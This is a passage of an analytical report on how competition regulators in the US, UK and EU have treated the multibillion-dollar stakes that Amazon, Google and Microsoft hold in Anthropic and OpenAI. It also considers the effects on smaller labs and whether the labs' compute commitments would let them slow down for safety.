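Ferguson's criticism of the evidence was fair in January 2025, but the partnerships have since grown much larger. The FTC's report listed $24.3 billion of investments by the three cloud companies in the two labs. By the end of November 2026, they had invested about $120 billion: $68 billion from Amazon, $33 billion from Google and at least $19 billion from Microsoft. Amazon had also invested in OpenAI, and Microsoft in Anthropic, and the FTC had studied neither pairing.

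### The UK decisions

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) looked at Amazon's partnership with Anthropic in 2024. It could investigate only if the partnership counted as a "relevant merger situation" under UK law. To qualify, Amazon and Anthropic had to have stopped being distinct businesses, which can happen when one gains "material influence" over the other. Anthropic also had to be large enough in the UK, or the two companies together had to supply a large enough share of some product there.

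The CMA decided in *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (27 September 2024) that it had no jurisdiction. The partnership met neither size test, so the CMA did not need to decide whether Amazon had material influence, as The Independent's *Competition regulator clears Amazon’s partnership with AI firm Anthropic* reported. "Clears" in that headline is misleading, because the CMA never assessed whether the partnership harmed competition.

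Two months later, the CMA's *Alphabet Inc. (Google LLC) / Anthropic merger inquiry* (2024) found that Google's partnership with Anthropic did not qualify for investigation either.

Anthropic would probably meet the turnover test today. In 2024 the test required UK turnover of more than £70 million, and Parliament has since raised that to £100 million. Anthropic's revenue is now about $68 billion a year, so it would meet the test even if well under 1 percent of that came from the UK. A new Amazon investment could therefore force the CMA to decide whether Amazon has influence over Anthropic, a question it avoided in 2024.

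### What happened after the OpenAI investment

No US, UK or EU competition authority appears to have announced an investigation into Amazon's investment in OpenAI by early December 2026, though politicians and regulators have been active on related issues.

In April 2025, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Ron Wyden wrote to Google and Microsoft about their partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI. They were concerned that the deals might violate antitrust law, raise prices and reduce choice (Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, 2025). They did not write to Amazon, which had not yet invested in OpenAI.

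In January 2026 Ferguson, by then the FTC's chairman, said the agency would investigate deals in which a large company hires most of a start-up's staff instead of buying it. Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal urged the FTC and the Justice Department to stop companies from using such deals to avoid the usual merger reviews. Their complaint resembles the one about minority stakes, but Amazon did not hire OpenAI's staff.

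The FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives in October 2026, on the day Anthropic filed for its listing. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) describes that investigation as being about AI safety, not ownership.

In November, Khan, who has left the FTC, told Axios that the cloud companies' stakes in Anthropic created "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators had worried about, Lichtenberg reports.

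### Why minority stakes often escape merger review

Merger law focuses on takeovers. The European Union reviews an investment as a merger only if the investor gains decisive influence over the company. A 6 percent stake without special rights would almost never qualify.

US law requires companies to notify the FTC and the Justice Department before buying voting shares above a certain value, but generally not before buying nonvoting shares. Companies can also buy convertible notes without notice and need to file only before converting them into voting shares. Amazon bought convertible notes from Anthropic and converted some of them into nonvoting shares, so it could build a stake worth $161 billion largely without having to notify either agency.

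Lichtenberg compares the nonvoting shares to those Microsoft bought in 1997 from Apple, then a struggling competitor.

Amazon's OpenAI shares are probably different because they appear to carry votes. The purchase also needed regulatory approvals, which Amazon has not named. Amazon and OpenAI may well have notified the US authorities. Such filings are confidential, and if officials don't object, the buyer can complete the purchase without a public decision. The lack of an announced investigation therefore does not prove that nobody reviewed the deal.

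US authorities can also challenge a minority stake after the purchase. The Clayton Act, the main US law on mergers, forbids buying shares in a company if the purchase may substantially reduce competition, and it sets no minimum percentage. But the authorities would have to show how Amazon's stake could reduce competition, which is hard when the owner cannot vote or appoint directors.

The US government tried to break up one such partnership by proposing, in its antitrust case against Google, that Google be made to sell its stake in Anthropic. According to *Anthropic Follow the Money*, Anthropic told the court that a forced sale would help the largest technology companies. Anthropic had an interest in protecting its share price, but its argument has some merit. A sudden sale of about a seventh of the company could have made it harder for Anthropic to raise the money to compete with much richer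 companies. Google kept the stake and has since bought far more shares.

### The case against the concentration argument

An Amazon spokesperson told The Independent in 2024 that by investing in Anthropic, the company was "helping to spur entry and competition in generative AI". Anthropic's growth since then supports this. In 2023, OpenAI was well ahead and depended on Microsoft. Amazon's money and chips helped Anthropic grow into a competitor that now has higher revenue than OpenAI.

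Each lab also now has more funders. OpenAI can raise money from Amazon, Nvidia, SoftBank and many funds, and buy computing power from several clouds. GeekWire concluded in February that the "era of exclusive AI relationships is over". A lab with several large backers can refuse unreasonable demands from any one of them.

Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia now back both OpenAI and Anthropic. Adding funders has made the two labs less dependent on a single company than OpenAI was in 2023, but it has also increased the overlap between their investors, so the same small group has an interest in how both labs perform.

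Anthropic's fundraising is stronger evidence that other sources of capital exist. About $50 billion of its Series H came from investors other than the hyperscalers, led by the investment firms Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia. Sovereign wealth funds, pension managers and three memory-chip makers also invested. Anthropic's listing then raised $91.6 billion from the public.

By 2026, Anthropic could also have managed without the cloud companies' money. Amazon, Google and Microsoft had supplied about $46 billion before the listing, if Microsoft paid its full commitment. Anthropic could have returned all of it and still had about $85 billion. The early investments mattered more than these totals suggest, because Anthropic was small then and had few other ways to get so much computing.

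OpenAI has fewer alternatives for now. Anthropic named 31 investors other than Amazon in its Series H, and they invested an average of about $1.6 billion each, not counting the hyperscalers' $15 billion. OpenAI would have needed about 30 more investors of that size just to replace Amazon. A company growing as fast as Anthropic was in May could find that many, but OpenAI would probably have struggled, given its slow progress with its latest round.

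A stock market listing would give OpenAI access to a much larger pool of money. AllMind reports that OpenAI said in June 2026 that it had filed confidentially for one. A confidential filing does not commit a company to list, and OpenAI had not listed by early December.

The cloud companies could keep their position as suppliers even if the labs had more investors. If a pension fund buys $1 billion of Anthropic's shares, Anthropic may spend much of that money on computing from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic's listing should therefore reassure people who worry mainly about who owns the labs much more than people who worry about who supplies their computing.

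### The effect on smaller labs

FTC staff were concerned that a cloud company with a stake in one lab might be less willing to supply its competitors. For example, if a start-up wanted 100 megawatts of AWS capacity for a year to train a competitor to Claude, it would pay about $600 million at roughly the rate in OpenAI's contract. AWS would earn the same by renting that capacity to Anthropic, but Amazon owns 14.6 percent of Anthropic and would lose a little if the start-up succeeded.

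A start-up's small size would probably limit its access to AWS capacity more than Amazon's stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic would. Those two companies can sign contracts for eight or ten years, and Amazon can build whole data centres around their orders. A start-up with two years of cash cannot make that commitment. While AWS is short of capacity, new customers have to compete for what remains after the large contracts are filled.

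Amazon's deal with Adept, an AI start-up that had been building large general-purpose models, is the best-documented case of a smaller competitor dropping out. In 2024 Amazon hired staff from Adept and licensed its models and datasets, and Adept turned to building products for businesses. Senator Wyden's office published a letter arguing that Amazon had in effect acquired Adept without having to notify the authorities, and that Amazon had a conflict of interest because it had invested $4 billion in Anthropic, an Adept competitor.

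Amazon may have removed Adept as a competitor to Anthropic, but not necessarily on purpose, and Adept might not have been able to keep up on its own. Training leading models was already very expensive in 2024, and Amazon wanted Adept's people for its own AI work, which also competes with Anthropic.

Revenue among AI start-ups has become concentrated, with OpenAI and Anthropic together taking 89 percent, according to The Information. The cloud companies' money and chips helped both labs grow, but the labs also had the most popular products. None of the regulators has published evidence that a cloud company protected its stake by refusing computing power to a smaller lab, so Ferguson's objection that the list of harms was speculative still applies on this point.

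Smaller developers also benefit from the cloud companies. AWS sells more than a hundred models through Bedrock, which gives small developers access to customers they could not easily reach themselves. This helps companies with cheap or specialised models much more than it helps start-ups trying to pay for frontier training.

### Whether a lab could slow down for safety

Anthropic filed to go public weeks after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower work on frontier models, according to PBS News' *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The company was asking investors to pay for rapid growth while Amodei wanted the industry to move more carefully.

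Mowshowitz, who writes about AI risk, thought the filing understated both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. In October, he interpreted Anthropic's position as being that it would let outside evaluators work inside the company on its own initiative, but that the rest of Amodei's proposals needed the whole industry to take part. Anthropic also told investors in the filing that it would lose to competitors if it did not get AI to improve AI, which Mowshowitz considers the core of its business plan.

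Amazon cannot order Anthropic to keep going, because it has no vote. In that respect, Anthropic's founders have more freedom than the managers of most listed companies, whose shareholders can replace the board if they are unhappy with growth.

Anthropic's contracts limit how long it could afford to delay training new models. Its commitments for the 12 months from October 2026 average nearly $6 billion a month, and it owes Amazon and Google their minimum payments even if it trains nothing. It could afford a short delay, because it could use the idle training chips to serve customers who have been running into usage limits. A long delay would be harder to afford, because Anthropic needs its sales to keep growing to pay for everything it has ordered, and a lab that stops releasing better models will probably lose customers.

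Compared with Anthropic, OpenAI has less money to meet its commitments and much larger losses, so a long delay would be even harder for it. If Anthropic alone slowed down and ordered less new capacity, AWS could rent the chips to OpenAI. That would help OpenAI train its next model sooner, which is a good reason to want the whole industry to slow down together.
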